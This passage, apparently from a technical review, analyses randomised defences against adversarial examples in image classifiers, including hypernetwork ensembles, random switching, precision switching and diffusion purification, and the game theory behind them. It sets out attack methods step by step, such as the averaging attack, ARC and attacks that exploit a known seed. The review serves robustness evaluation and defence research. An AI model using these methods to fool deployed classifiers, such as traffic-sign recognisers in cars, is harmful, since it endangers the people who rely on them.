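For each frame, Sardino generates between 3 and 100 networks, which vote on the sign as in the 2019 design. If the share of votes for the most common answer is above a threshold, Sardino returns that answer. Otherwise it flags the input for a human to classify. With 20 networks and a threshold of 80%, for example, Sardino would return "stop" if 18 networks voted for it, but would flag the input if only 12 did. A higher threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

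Song and colleagues generated 100,000 networks, whose accuracies ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained network. A vote of 100 generated networks was about half a percentage point more accurate than the conventional one. Generating 100 networks took about 10 milliseconds on a small computer suitable for a car, whereas retraining 20 took 45 minutes in their 2019 design. The system has no time to test the networks before using them, since testing one ensemble of 100 on 4,410 images took 7.2 seconds.

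The number of networks depends on how much time is left after another program has found the signs in the frame. If the camera takes f frames a second, finding the signs takes t seconds and there are k of them, each sign gets

(1/f − t) / k seconds

At 25 frames a second, the system has 40 milliseconds per frame. Finding the signs takes 12, which leaves 28 milliseconds for a single sign or about 3 milliseconds each for nine. Three milliseconds is enough to generate about 30 networks but not to run them too. On busy roads in Singapore, the system stayed close to its target times with up to nine objects in view. But more networks gave better protection, so an attacker might be able to weaken the defence by putting up extra signs.

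### How well Sardino stops attacks

In the main tests, the attacker has the training data but not the hypernetwork, and relies on transfer from a substitute network. The table shows the results at a threshold where about 2% of harmless inputs caused false alarms.

| Attack | Fooled the substitute | Stopped by Sardino |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step along the gradient | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Search for a small change | 100% | 97.5% |
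| One alteration for all images | 45% | 91.5% |
| Visible patch | 33.1% | 88.2% |

Sardino did better than the other ensembles in the comparison, including retrained ones, which suggests that the generated networks are usefully different. The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because most of those examples didn't fool the network they were built on. If both columns count the same images, Sardino reduced the success rate of patches from 33.1% to 11.8%. Patches matter most for a car, since an attacker can stick them on a real sign. Sardino did best against the attack that searches for a small change, and the 2018 experiments with weight noise suggest that attacks which stop just past the boundary are the easiest to undo.

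Song and colleagues count an example as stopped if Sardino flags it, because they assume the human always classifies flagged images correctly. A driver cannot check an image within a 40-millisecond frame. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 2%, a harmless sign would cause one every two seconds on average at 25 frames a second. A real car would need some automatic response to a flag, such as slowing down, and an attacker might then only want to cause flags.

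The networks are also small. Each generated weight comes from a layer of 64 units, so the hypernetwork needs about 64 weights of its own for every weight it produces. With this design, a model with a billion weights would need a hypernetwork with about 64 billion. A server handling several requests at once would also have to hold separate weights for each one.

### An attacker who has the hypernetwork

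Song and colleagues also tested an attacker who obtains the exact ensemble in use. This attacker fooled Sardino 52% of the time when the false alarm rate was 1.1%, and 37% of the time when it was 5.2%. Voting and flagging offer only moderate protection once the attacker knows the ensemble. The defence does not cover an intruder who can read every new ensemble as Sardino generates it. Song and colleagues argue that such an intruder would simply take over the whole system, which seems reasonable for a car but less so when the intruder can read memory but not change it.

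Comparing the 52% with the low success rates in the table exaggerates the value of a fresh draw, because the attacker in the table also had only a single substitute network and knew nothing about the hypernetwork. A fairer comparison is with an attacker who has the hypernetwork and lacks only the random numbers. Song and colleagues let this attacker generate an ensemble, build adversarial examples against it and try them on new ensembles from the same hypernetwork. They plot the results without giving figures, but describe the defence rates as much higher than the 48% and 63% achieved when the attacker had the ensemble in use, which suggests that keeping the draw secret helps here.

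But examples built on one ensemble may exploit quirks of that ensemble. An attacker who has the hypernetwork can generate new networks as quickly as Sardino does, about 10,000 a second on the same small computer, and look for alterations that fool most of them. Song and colleagues do not report this kind of averaging attack, which eliminated the apparent benefit of learned weight noise.

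## Drawing a new architecture for each request

Sardino's hypernetwork is far larger than the networks it generates. Varying a network's structure takes less storage, because the operator can keep one model and use a different part or version of it for each request. Researchers have tried dropping units at random, switching among parallel blocks or sub-networks, and changing the numerical precision. Some have made a network stop at a randomly chosen layer to protect against corrupted memory.

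### Dropping units at random

*Stochastic activation pruning* removes some of a layer's units at random while the network is processing an input. It tends to keep the units with large outputs, which matter more to the answer. For a layer with outputs h₁, h₂, …, the system makes r random picks, and each pick selects unit j with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The same unit can come up more than once. Any unit that never comes up gets an output of zero, and each surviving output becomes

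hⱼ / (1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r)

The divisor is the unit's chance of surviving, so the unit's average output over many draws stays the same.

In the toy network, the original sign at (0.6, 0.5) gives h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.4, so each pick selects the first unit 64% of the time. Two picks have three possible outcomes.

| Units kept | Probability | Score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 46% | 0.13 | Stop |
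| h1 only | 40% | 0.81 | Stop |
| h2 only | 13% | −0.67 | Speed limit |

The average score is still 0.3, but the network now misreads the sign 13% of the time. Larger networks lose less accuracy because each unit contributes less to the answer. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* applied the method to a trained 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, making as many picks in each layer as the layer had units. The network needed no retraining, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to 83.3%.

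The strongest attack in the paper took many small gradient steps and could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels. It cut the unpruned network's accuracy to 31.0%. Against the pruned network, the attack estimated the gradient from ten random draws of the pruning at each step and left accuracy at 76.7%. Adversarial examples built against the unpruned network, with no allowance for pruning, cut the pruned network's accuracy further, to 50.8%. An attack on the pruned network itself ought to do at least that well, so the 76.7% mainly reflects a weak attack. The paper attributes the weakness to the amount of computation needed to estimate gradients through the pruning and the noise in those estimates.

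The transfer from the unpruned network also means the pruned versions share many of its weaknesses. Other researchers later broke the defence with an averaging attack.

The paper also tested *dropout*, which removes units regardless of the size of their outputs. Dropout produces at least as many variants as pruning, but it added little robustness, even in networks trained with it. The paper suggests this is because training with dropout tends to make all the thinned-out networks compute much the same function.

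### Switching among parallel blocks

*Hierarchical random switching* splits a network into consecutive blocks and stores several versions of each, with the same layout but different weights. Whenever the system runs the network, it picks one version of each block at random. This changes the route through the stored blocks but not the network's layout. Two blocks with 30 versions each provide 30 × 30 = 900 routes from only 60 stored blocks.

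Every version of a block has to work with every version of the others. Training achieves this by starting at the input end:

1. Train several complete networks from different random starting weights. Keep the first block of each and freeze its weights.
2. For each version of the second block, start again from random weights and train that block and everything after it. The system keeps switching among the frozen first blocks during this training.
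3. Freeze the finished second blocks and continue in the same way until every block has all its versions.

The training time therefore grows with the number of stored blocks, which is much smaller than the number of routes.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* used two blocks. The version with 900 routes was 78.7% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79.2% for the original network. Two attacks of 100 gradient steps, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, succeeded against the switching network 51.1% and 54.5% of the time. Both succeeded every time against activation pruning, dropout and random noise. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step made the attacks only slightly more successful, and building examples on one fixed route made them less successful.

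The ordinary attack already encountered new random routes from step to step, which may explain why deliberate averaging added so little. All these attacks tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer should succeed at least as often, so robust accuracy may be below the 45% that the better attack suggests.

### Sub-networks of an untrained network

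Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, looked for useful networks inside larger ones that nobody had trained. They filled a network with random weights θ and left those weights alone. Training instead chose a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep:

minimum over m of [ maximum over δ of loss(f(m ⊙ θ; x + δ), y) ], with at most k ones in m

Here δ is any permitted alteration of the input x, y is the correct answer, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Every weight has a score, which training adjusts by following the gradient, and the mask keeps the k weights with the highest scores. Fu and colleagues call the resulting sub-networks *robust scratch tickets*. One that kept 20% of an 18-layer network's weights was within about 2.5 percentage points of the accuracy of the whole adversarially trained network, on both unaltered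 and attacked images.

The defence used six masks, which kept between 5% and 30% of the weights, and picked one at random for each input. A mask needs one bit per weight, or about 3% of the storage of a network with 32-bit weights. The table compares this system with adversarially trained conventional networks. The images come from CIFAR-10, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

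| Test | 18 layers, conventional | 18 layers, switching | Wide 32 layers, conventional | Wide 32 layers, switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images | 81.7% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.9% |
| 20 gradient steps on one model | 50.2% | 63.9% | 52.3% | 67.6% |
| 20 steps, averaging six gradients | – | 57.6% | – | 65.0% |
| 20 steps on the six models' average answer | – | 59.1% | – | 62.1% |
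| AutoAttack | 46.4% | 51.9% | 49.7% | 56.1% |

Switching added 13.7 percentage points to the smaller network's robust accuracy when the attacker built examples on a single randomly chosen sub-network. The gain fell to 7.4 points when the attacker averaged the gradients of all six, and to 5.5 points under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

The AutoAttack result also gives a rough estimate of how well attacks transfer between sub-networks. The attacker and the system each picked one of the six sub-networks at random, so they picked the same one a sixth of the time. The individual sub-networks kept about 45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Overall accuracy was 51.9%, so it must have been about 53% when the picks differed. Accuracy without an attack was 77.5%, so an attack on the wrong sub-network still lowered accuracy by about three-quarters as much as an attack on the right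 one. Fu and colleagues do not report results for a version of AutoAttack that targets all six sub-networks at once. Such an attack would probably reduce the gain further.

### Changing the numerical precision

A computer stores each weight with a certain number of bits. Rounding the weights so that they need fewer bits is called *quantisation*. With b bits there are 2^b possible values, so for weights between −1 and 1 the gap between neighbouring values is

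2 / (2^b − 1)

The gap between adjacent quantised weight values is 0.13 at 4 bits and 0.008 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.7 would become 0.733 at 4 bits and 0.702 at 8 bits.

Random precision switch stores one model and rounds it to a randomly chosen precision for each input. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) introduced random precision for training and inference, and *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021), from the same research group, combines random precision switch with a chip design for running networks at different precisions. Low precisions need less computation, so this randomisation can save time and energy.

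The training goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of precisions, here from 4 to 16 bits, and create one set of full-precision weights.
2. Give each precision its own *batch normalisation*, the step that rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. Rounding changes the average and spread, so one shared setting would suit some precisions badly.
3. For each batch of training images, pick a precision at random. Round the weights and the units' outputs to that precision, and switch to its normalisation.
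4. Build adversarial examples against the rounded network.
5. Use the rounded network's errors on those examples to update the stored full-precision weights and the normalisation for that precision.
6. Return to step 3 with the next batch, and continue until training is complete.

Rounding turns a smooth change in a weight into a series of jumps, so the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to update the stored weights. Training of this kind therefore normally calculates the update as if the rounding had not happened.

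At inference, the system does the following for each input:

1. Pick a precision at random from the set.
2. Round the stored weights to it and switch to its normalisation.
3. Run the network, rounding the units' outputs along the way, and return the answer.

The argument for the defence rests on a *transfer matrix*, a table showing how well attacks transfer between precisions. Each row is the precision at which the attacker builds the examples, each column is the precision at which the network runs, and each cell is the resulting accuracy. Accuracy is lowest on the diagonal, where the two precisions match. The full-precision networks used for comparison kept 51.2% or 47.1% accuracy, depending on the kind of adversarial training. For the faster, one-step kind, the paper's main results list 41.76% instead, with no explanation for the difference.

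The paper claims that switching improves robust accuracy by up to 24.48 percentage points. That figure comes from a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs and changes each pixel by up to 12/255. Changing the precision between queries disturbs those estimates, so much of the gain may come from disrupting the attack.

The main tests also assume that the attacker picks a precision at random. If the set contains every whole number of bits from 4 to 16, the attacker matches the system's precision once in 13 attempts on average, and the expected accuracy is the average of the whole matrix. A sensible attacker would choose the row with the lowest average or attack all the precisions together. An attack adapted to the defence in this way left accuracy at 60.1%, compared with 51.2% for the full-precision network. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 54.6% and 47.2%. These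 gains of 9.0 and 7.4 points reflect the defence's value better than the figure of 24.48.

### Do attacks transfer between precisions?

Random precision switch works only if an attack built against the network at one precision usually fails at another, and researchers disagree about whether this is the case. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports that attacks transfer very poorly between precisions and suggests two causes: rounding can erase a small change in the input at one precision but enlarge it at another, and the gradients at two precisions can point in different directions. It also warns that rounding the units' outputs can hide useful gradients from an attacker while leaving the network vulnerable.

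However, attackers can choose a model that produces more transferable examples. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) found that substitute networks with extremely low precision were good at producing examples that worked at unknown precisions, and even on unknown architectures. *David and Goliath* (2024) tested several training-based defences, including one designed to reduce transfer, and found that none solved the problem.

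Visible patches transfer especially well between networks. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, built patches on a 20-layer network at 32 bits and tried them on a 56-layer network for CIFAR-10. The patches succeeded 84.2% of the time when the second network ran at 32 bits and 75.2% at 2 bits, so changing both the architecture and the precision left the attack mostly intact. Reducing the precision helped more on ImageNet, where the success rate of one patch attack on a 34-layer network fell from 99.3% at 32 bits to 66.3% at 5 bits and 56.3% at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues regard Double-Win Quant as strong against small changes to pixels but weak against patches.

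They attribute the difference to the strong, concentrated signals that a patch produces in features many networks learn to recognise. Changes spread thinly across an image depend more on the details of one network. The disagreement may therefore stem partly from testing different attacks. Since an attacker can choose the method, a defender should plan for the best transfer anyone has achieved.

### A million routes with the same weakness

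A system's *nominal variety* is the number of different models it can draw. Its *effective variety* is how much those models differ in the mistakes they make, and the defence against adversarial examples depends on effective variety.

Suppose a network has ten layers, with four interchangeable blocks in each. A route uses one block per layer, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 routes. If an unaltered input scores 3.5 and the attacker's change lowers the score by 1 for each vulnerable block on the route, every route with at least four vulnerable blocks will misclassify the altered input.

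If three of the four blocks in each layer are vulnerable, the number of routes that still give the right answer is

1 + (10 × 3) + (45 × 3²) + (120 × 3³) = 3,676

The four terms count routes with zero, one, two and three vulnerable blocks. The change fools the other 1,044,900 routes, or 99.6% of the total. Doubling the number of blocks in each layer to eight, with six vulnerable, increases the number of routes to more than a billion, but the change still fools 99.6% of them.

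If only one of the four blocks in each layer is vulnerable, the change fools 22% of the routes. The number of routes is still 1,048,576, so the improvement comes entirely from the blocks having different weaknesses.

More generally, suppose that there are n equally likely variants and the attacker builds an example on one of them. Let s be the chance that it fools that variant, and t the average chance that it fools a different one. Then

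chance of success = s/n + (1 − 1/n) × t

With s = 100% and t = 70%, the attacker succeeds 85% of the time against two variants, 73% against ten and 70% against a million. Adding variants makes the attacker less likely to choose the right one, but it cannot push the success rate below t. An attacker who builds the example against many variants at once may do better than t.

Tests of hierarchical random switching show how much the two kinds of variety can differ. In the table, nominal bits are log₂ of the number of routes, and effective bits are again −log₂ of the attack's success rate, here for changes of up to 8/255.

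| Blocks × versions of each | Routes | Accuracy, unaltered images | Attack success | Nominal bits | Effective bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 5 | 5 | 78.8% | 85.5% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 × 5 | 25 | 78.7% | 81.2% | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 × 5 | 125 | 74.9% | 65.9% | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 × 30 | 900 | 78.7% | 54.5% | 9.8 | 0.9 |

Even with 900 routes, the randomness was worth less than one bit to the defender. Still, going from 25 routes to 900 gave the two-block network more protection without reducing its accuracy. The scratch tickets benefited less from extra variants. Increasing the number of sub-networks from five to seven raised the 18-layer network's robust accuracy from 63.6% to 64.0% against an attacker who targeted one of them at random.

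The gradient's variation between draws gives an early indication of effective variety. In the switching experiments, the gradient's standard deviation was 0.03 for activation pruning, which the researchers applied to only one layer, and 0.80 for switching with 900 routes. Averaged over several attack strengths, 29.2% of attacks failed against the unprotected network, 29.4% against pruning and 69.7% against switching. A large spread does not prove that the variants have different weak spots, because noisy gradients can also make a weak attack fail. Testing each variant on adversarial examples built against the others, and against many of them together, directly measures how well attacks transfer between variants.

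## What randomness achieves against an attacker who knows the odds

If an attacker knows how the operator makes the variants and how likely each one is, the only thing they don't know is which variant will handle a given request. Researchers analyse this as a game in which the defender first chooses a set of models and the probability of using each. The attacker studies those choices and picks one alteration for each input, and the system draws a model only after that.

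### Matching pennies

Suppose two models, L and R, both classify the same stop sign correctly. An attacker can darken either its left side, which fools only L, or its right side, which fools only R.

| | Darken left | Darken right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model L | Wrong | Right |
| Model R | Right | Wrong |

If the defender always uses model L, the attacker darkens the left side and wins every time. Always using model R fails in the same way. If the defender uses L with probability q, darkening the left succeeds with probability q and darkening the right with probability 1 − q. The attacker chooses the side more likely to work, so the defender does best with q = 1/2, and the attack then succeeds half the time. This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player hides a coin heads or tails up and the other guesses which.

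The attacker can also randomise. Darkening each side half the time succeeds half the time, whichever model the defender uses, so in this game it doesn't matter who has to reveal their odds first. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for games in which both sides may randomise. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) develops attacks that choose at random among several alterations to keep accuracy low on every model in a set.

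Now suppose the attacker finds a sticker that fools both models. They use it every time and always succeed, whatever the value of q.

### The average model and the best model

For one input, let Sᵢ(τ) be 1 if the alteration τ fools model i and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the probability that the system uses model i. The attacker has to choose a single τ, so their chance of success is

maximum over τ of [ p₁S₁(τ) + … + pₙSₙ(τ) ]

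An attacker who saw the draw first could choose the best alteration for each model separately, and would succeed with probability

p₁ × (maximum of S₁) + … + pₙ × (maximum of Sₙ)

No single alteration τ does better against model i than the best alteration for that model. Each term in the first expression is therefore no larger than the matching term in the second, so the first total is no larger than the second. The second total is the average success rate when each model is attacked separately with its best alteration, so an attack on a mixture never succeeds more often than this average.

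Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove this for any distribution over models, including noise added to weights. They call the difference between the two expressions the *matching penny gap*:

attack success on the mixture = average success on its members − matching penny gap

The gap is what the secrecy of the draw is worth.

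But a defender could use the best model all the time. A mixture beats its best member only if it improves on the average model by more than the best member does. Suppose that out of ten images, model C is vulnerable on four, and model D on those four and four others. If one alteration fools both models on each shared image, attacks on an even mixture succeed on 4 + 4 × ½ = 6 images on average, compared with 4 for model C alone. If the two models need different alterations on every shared image, the figure falls to 4 × ½ + 4 × ½ = 4, which only matches model C, and no other choice of odds does better. So adding a weak model for variety can easily make the defence worse.

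Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give examples at both extremes. In one, a single data point sits inside a ring of straight decision boundaries, each exactly as far away as the attacker can reach. An attack on any one known model always succeeds, but the attacker can never reach two boundaries at once, so an attack on a model chosen at random from all of them never succeeds. This result depends on the attacker's exact reach. In two dimensions, an attacker who could reach 10% further would cross about 14% of the boundaries with one alteration, and one who could reach twice as far would cross a third.

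In the opposite example, the models' boundaries are parallel. An alteration that reaches the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one, so the gap is zero and no mixture beats the best fixed model. Adding noise to a network's weights would come close to this case if it mostly shifted the boundary without turning it. That may be why noisy copies of one network did so much worse than separately trained networks in the 2018 tests.

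### When a fixed rule can replace the draw

If a model has only two possible answers, randomness is unnecessary in principle. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every randomised model of this kind there is a fixed one that is at least as robust. The fixed model computes the probability that a random draw would answer "stop", and answers "stop" if that probability exceeds some threshold.

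Suppose the strongest attack on a speed limit sign raises the randomised model's probability of answering "stop" to 0.3. The randomised model is then wrong 30% of the time. A fixed model that answers "stop" whenever this probability exceeds a threshold t is wrong only if t is below 0.3, which is true of 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to every other input, so a fixed model with a randomly chosen threshold is on average as robust as the randomised model. At least one threshold must do as well as that average.

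For a mixture of a few models, the fixed rule is a weighted vote. The system has to run every model to take the vote but only one for a random draw, so randomness can be a substitute for voting that needs less compute. With weight noise, the system would need enough draws to estimate the probability before it could apply the fixed rule.

The result doesn't extend to three or more answers. Suppose three speed-limit signs, 30, 50 and 80, are equally common. The attacker can make three ambiguous images, one for each pair of signs, by altering either sign in the pair. No image can be made from all three signs.

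A fixed model has to give each ambiguous image one answer. A sign is safe only if the model correctly identifies it in both of the images the attacker can turn it into. If the 30 sign is safe, the model answers "30" for one of the 50 sign's two images and one of the 80 sign's, so neither of those signs is safe. At most one of the three signs can therefore be safe, and robust accuracy is at most a third. A model that chooses at random between the two signs an image could have come from is right half the time, whatever the attacker does.

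Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit Trillos and others with proving that such cases exist. A follow-up paper, *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025), concludes that randomness can be crucial when there are many possible answers. The German traffic sign networks have 43 possible answers, so the two-answer result does not apply to them, but it is unclear how often real images resemble the three-sign example.

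### A price for every attack

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that for any fixed model with two answers, some mixture does better. The results are compatible because their attacker pays a price λ, between 0 and 1, for every altered input:

attacker's score = share of wrong answers − λ × share of inputs altered

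The penalty represents limits on the attacker, such as the number of queries they can make, and with it no pair of fixed strategies is stable. Once the attacker has chosen the best attack on a model, the defender would do better with a different model, and the attacker then has to choose a new attack.

The mixture combines the original model with a second one that is the best reply to the attack on the first. The theorem requires the first model's share to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. If λ is 0.3, the system could use the first model 80% of the time. An attack that fools only the second model then succeeds 20% of the time, so its expected gain of 0.2 is less than the penalty of 0.3 and it isn't worth making. An attack that fools only the first model is still worth making, but it succeeds 80% of the time instead of always.

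The benefit the theorem guarantees shrinks as the attacker's penalty for altering images falls, and it is small when that penalty is close to zero. If λ is 0.01, the first model's share has to exceed 99%, so an attack that fools only the first model still succeeds more than 99% of the time.

### The averaging attack, step by step

All these results assume that the attacker finds the best alteration. In practice they need a method for finding it, and the usual one is the averaging attack. For an image x with the right answer y, and a limit of ε on the change to each pixel, it works as follows:

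1. Start with a small random alteration δ within the limit.
2. Generate k draws, r₁ to r_k, using the defender's own recipe.
3. For each draw, calculate the gradient of the loss at x + δ, which shows how to change each pixel to make the model more wrong.
4. Average the gradients: g = (1/k) × Σ ∇loss(f(x + δ; rⱼ), y)
5. Move each pixel a small step η in the direction given by the sign of its entry in g, and trim any change that exceeds the limit: δ ← clip(δ + η × sign(g), −ε, ε)
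6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, often a hundred times or more.
7. Test the finished example on new draws.

If the defender has only a few models, the attacker can skip the sampling and calculate the exact average.

Suppose one pixel's gradient averages 1 across draws, with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker who uses a single draw at each step moves the pixel in the right direction only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 draws raises this to 84%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. An attack that averages too few draws often steps the wrong way and fails, even though a successful alteration may exist. This is a form of *gradient masking*, in which unhelpful gradients hide a weakness without removing it.

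Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified this problem in 2018 and got past most of the defences proposed at the time. One of these, stochastic activation pruning, had survived a weaker averaging attack in its original tests, so a defence that withstands some averaging may still fall to a better attack. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* points out that an attacker can also target the base model behind pruning, dropout or added noise.

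### Aiming between two models

Pinot and colleagues tested their idea with a mixture of two networks. They trained the first adversarially and the second on adversarial examples built against the first, then used the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the mixture was 55% accurate under a 100-step averaging attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, the mixture was 80% accurate and the single network 83%.

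Simple arithmetic casts doubt on the 55%. Suppose the attacker ignores the second network and attacks only the first, which should then be right about 42% of the time, like the adversarially trained network tested alone. Even if the second network were always right, the mixture's accuracy would be at most

0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%

The averaging attack therefore seems to have done worse than an attack that ignored one of the networks.

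Dbouk and Shanbhag show how this can happen. When the models are linear, the average gradient is a weighted sum of the directions that would fool each one, so the attack targets an in-between model that the system may never use. Suppose the attacker can move an input a distance of 1, and that moving it 0.9 east fools one model while moving it 0.9 north fools the other. If the system picks each model half the time, an averaging attack that starts from the unaltered input moves it north-east, which takes it only 0.71 east and 0.71 north. This fools neither model, so the defence appears perfect, even though moving the input straight east or straight north would have succeeded half the time.

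Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the system uses most. At each step it combines the current alteration with the one that would best fool the next model and scales the result to fit the size limit. It keeps the new version only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They prove that, for linear models that choose between two answers, ARC finds a successful alteration whenever one exists, provided all the models classify the original input correctly. They also prove that the averaging attack has no such guarantee.

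They then attacked mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method, using five network designs on CIFAR-10. The mixtures had looked much stronger than a single adversarially trained network under the averaging attack, but they were weaker under ARC. The tests of hierarchical random switching also relied on averaged gradients, so they too may have missed successful attacks. Attacking models one at a time is practical for two networks and perhaps for a few hundred, but it would be much harder against a system like Sardino, where the attacker would have to work with a sample of the possible draws.

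These results don't rule out a useful mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), works out the conditions under which mixtures help and proposes a training method that held up against strong attacks. They acknowledge that the robustness they achieved falls considerably short of the theoretical limit.

### Cleaning images with random noise

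The clearest measurements of what an unknown seed contributes come from *diffusion-based purification*, a defence that uses random sampling noise but keeps the same weights for every request. It adds random noise to each incoming image, then cleans the image step by step with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. In the notation f(x; r), r is all the noise the system uses on one image.

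Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this defence against attackers with different knowledge. The table shows the share of images the system classified correctly. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks used an approximate gradient.

| Images | No attack | Plain attack | Averaging attack | Attacker knows the seed |
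| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

An attacker who knows the seed can build each example against the exact noise the system will use. On CIFAR-10, this lowers accuracy by 35.6 percentage points more than the averaging attack does.

Different seeds behave almost like different models here. By Liu and Wei's measure, the system's own noise affected the cleaned image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. Attacks built for two different seeds pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average correlation of 0.08 (1 would mean identical directions). Attacks built for one seed transferred poorly to another, leaving accuracy at 77.4% on CIFAR-10. Liu and Wei regard the averaging attack as a transfer attack too, because the attacker optimises it against many draws and then faces just one.

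The remaining 23.7% accuracy does not depend on secrecy. With the noise held fixed, cleaning shrank a small cluster of similar images to about a quarter of its original radius, and the attacker's changes shrank with it. Against an attacker who knew the seed, adding more noise and cleaning for longer raised accuracy to 35.3%. A cleaning system with no randomness could in principle offer the same protection.

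It is harder to tell how much the secret seed adds, because a better attack might do more damage without it. The developers of diffusion-based purification originally reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to Liu and Wei, a later evaluation that combined averaging with fully calculated gradients measured 46.8%, and another team measured 45.8%. These tests may have used different versions of the defence, but they suggest that 59.3% is also too high.

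According to Liu and Wei, an attack succeeds if it points close enough to the best direction for the seed in use. The averaging attack's correlation with that direction was only 0.17. They predict that averaging over many more draws would bring the attack closer and lower the system's accuracy. But if the best directions for different seeds correlate with each other at 0.08 on average, no single direction can correlate with them at more than about √0.08, or 0.28, on average. An attacker who didn't know the seed would therefore still be far from the best direction for most draws. This suggests that part of the protection is real, although the attacker might still succeed because each seed may have several weak directions.

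### The same noise for every image

Lucas and colleagues tested whether three defences still worked without randomness. They fixed the noise so that it was the same for every request, then attacked both the fixed and random versions. In one defence, many noisy copies of an image vote on the answer, and the two versions became equally robust once about five copies voted. In another, which adds noise and then refines the image with a different kind of network, the two versions were almost equally robust throughout.

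The third defence was diffusion-based purification on CIFAR-10, where the random version kept 88% accuracy under attack and the fixed version 67%. When Lucas and colleagues switched between two fixed seeds, accuracy was 83%, and three seeds did as well as full randomness. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the purification, since the fixed version kept about three-quarters of that robustness. In Liu and Wei's tests, the fixed version kept only a third under the plain attack.

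Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but the most likely reason is that Lucas and colleagues used a weaker attack. Their 88% is well above the developers' own 70.6%, and even slightly above the 86% that Liu and Wei's system scored without any attack. Lucas and colleagues used the defence's published code, and later evaluations found that the original testing had overestimated the defence's robustness.

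The result with three seeds also points to a weak attack. An attacker could pick one of the three and build an example for it, and accuracy would be 67% when the system used that seed. Even if accuracy were 95% with each of the other two, the average would be less than 86%. The attack in the experiment left accuracy at 88%, so it did worse than this simple strategy. Switching among three seeds adds little uncertainty for an attacker who knows all of them, but it can evidently make an attack less effective if the attack doesn't take the switching into account.

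The two teams may also have fixed different parts of the randomness. Liu and Wei fixed the noise in both the noise-adding and cleaning stages. Lucas and colleagues describe fixing only the noise added at the start, which they considered the sole source of randomness. If the cleaning steps also drew random numbers, the version Lucas and colleagues tested would still have been partly random, and therefore harder to attack. For both reasons, 23.7% is probably the better guide to how the defence performs when the attacker knows the seed.

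### Masked weakness or a working secret

One explanation for a large drop in accuracy when the attacker learns the seed is gradient masking, to which Liu and Wei attribute most of the apparent robustness. On this view, each variant is weak, and the randomness mainly stops the attack from finding the weakness. Earlier defences support this view. Learned weight noise, activation pruning and Pinot and colleagues' mixture all looked strong until someone designed a better attack, and none of those attacks required knowing the draw. An operator who relies on a secret seed is also exposed if it leaks or repeats, or if the attacker can keep trying until a favourable draw comes up.

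The other interpretation treats the seed like a cryptographic key. Cryptographers judge a cipher by assuming the attacker doesn't have the key, and an attacker who can't learn the seed can't carry out the attack that lowered accuracy to 23.7%. In the matching pennies example, each model always loses on its own, but the mixture loses only half the time. The attacker knows everything except which model will be drawn and still can't win more than half the time, so the improvement doesn't come from masking.

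The comparison with a cipher only goes so far, however. Someone who wants to read an encrypted message generally needs the key, whereas an attacker can fool a randomised model without the seed whenever one alteration works on most draws. Both interpretations can be partly right about the same defence, because the measured drop combines three quantities:

measured drop = matching penny gap + damage the attack without the seed failed to find − damage the attack with the seed failed to find

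The matching penny gap is real protection as long as the draw stays secret. The second quantity, masked weakness, looks like protection until someone finds a better attack. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 test, the measured drop was 35.6 points. If the later estimates of about 46% apply to the same system, at least 13 of those points were masked weakness. Testing with known attacks can't show whether the remaining 22 or so are real protection or would shrink further under a better attack.

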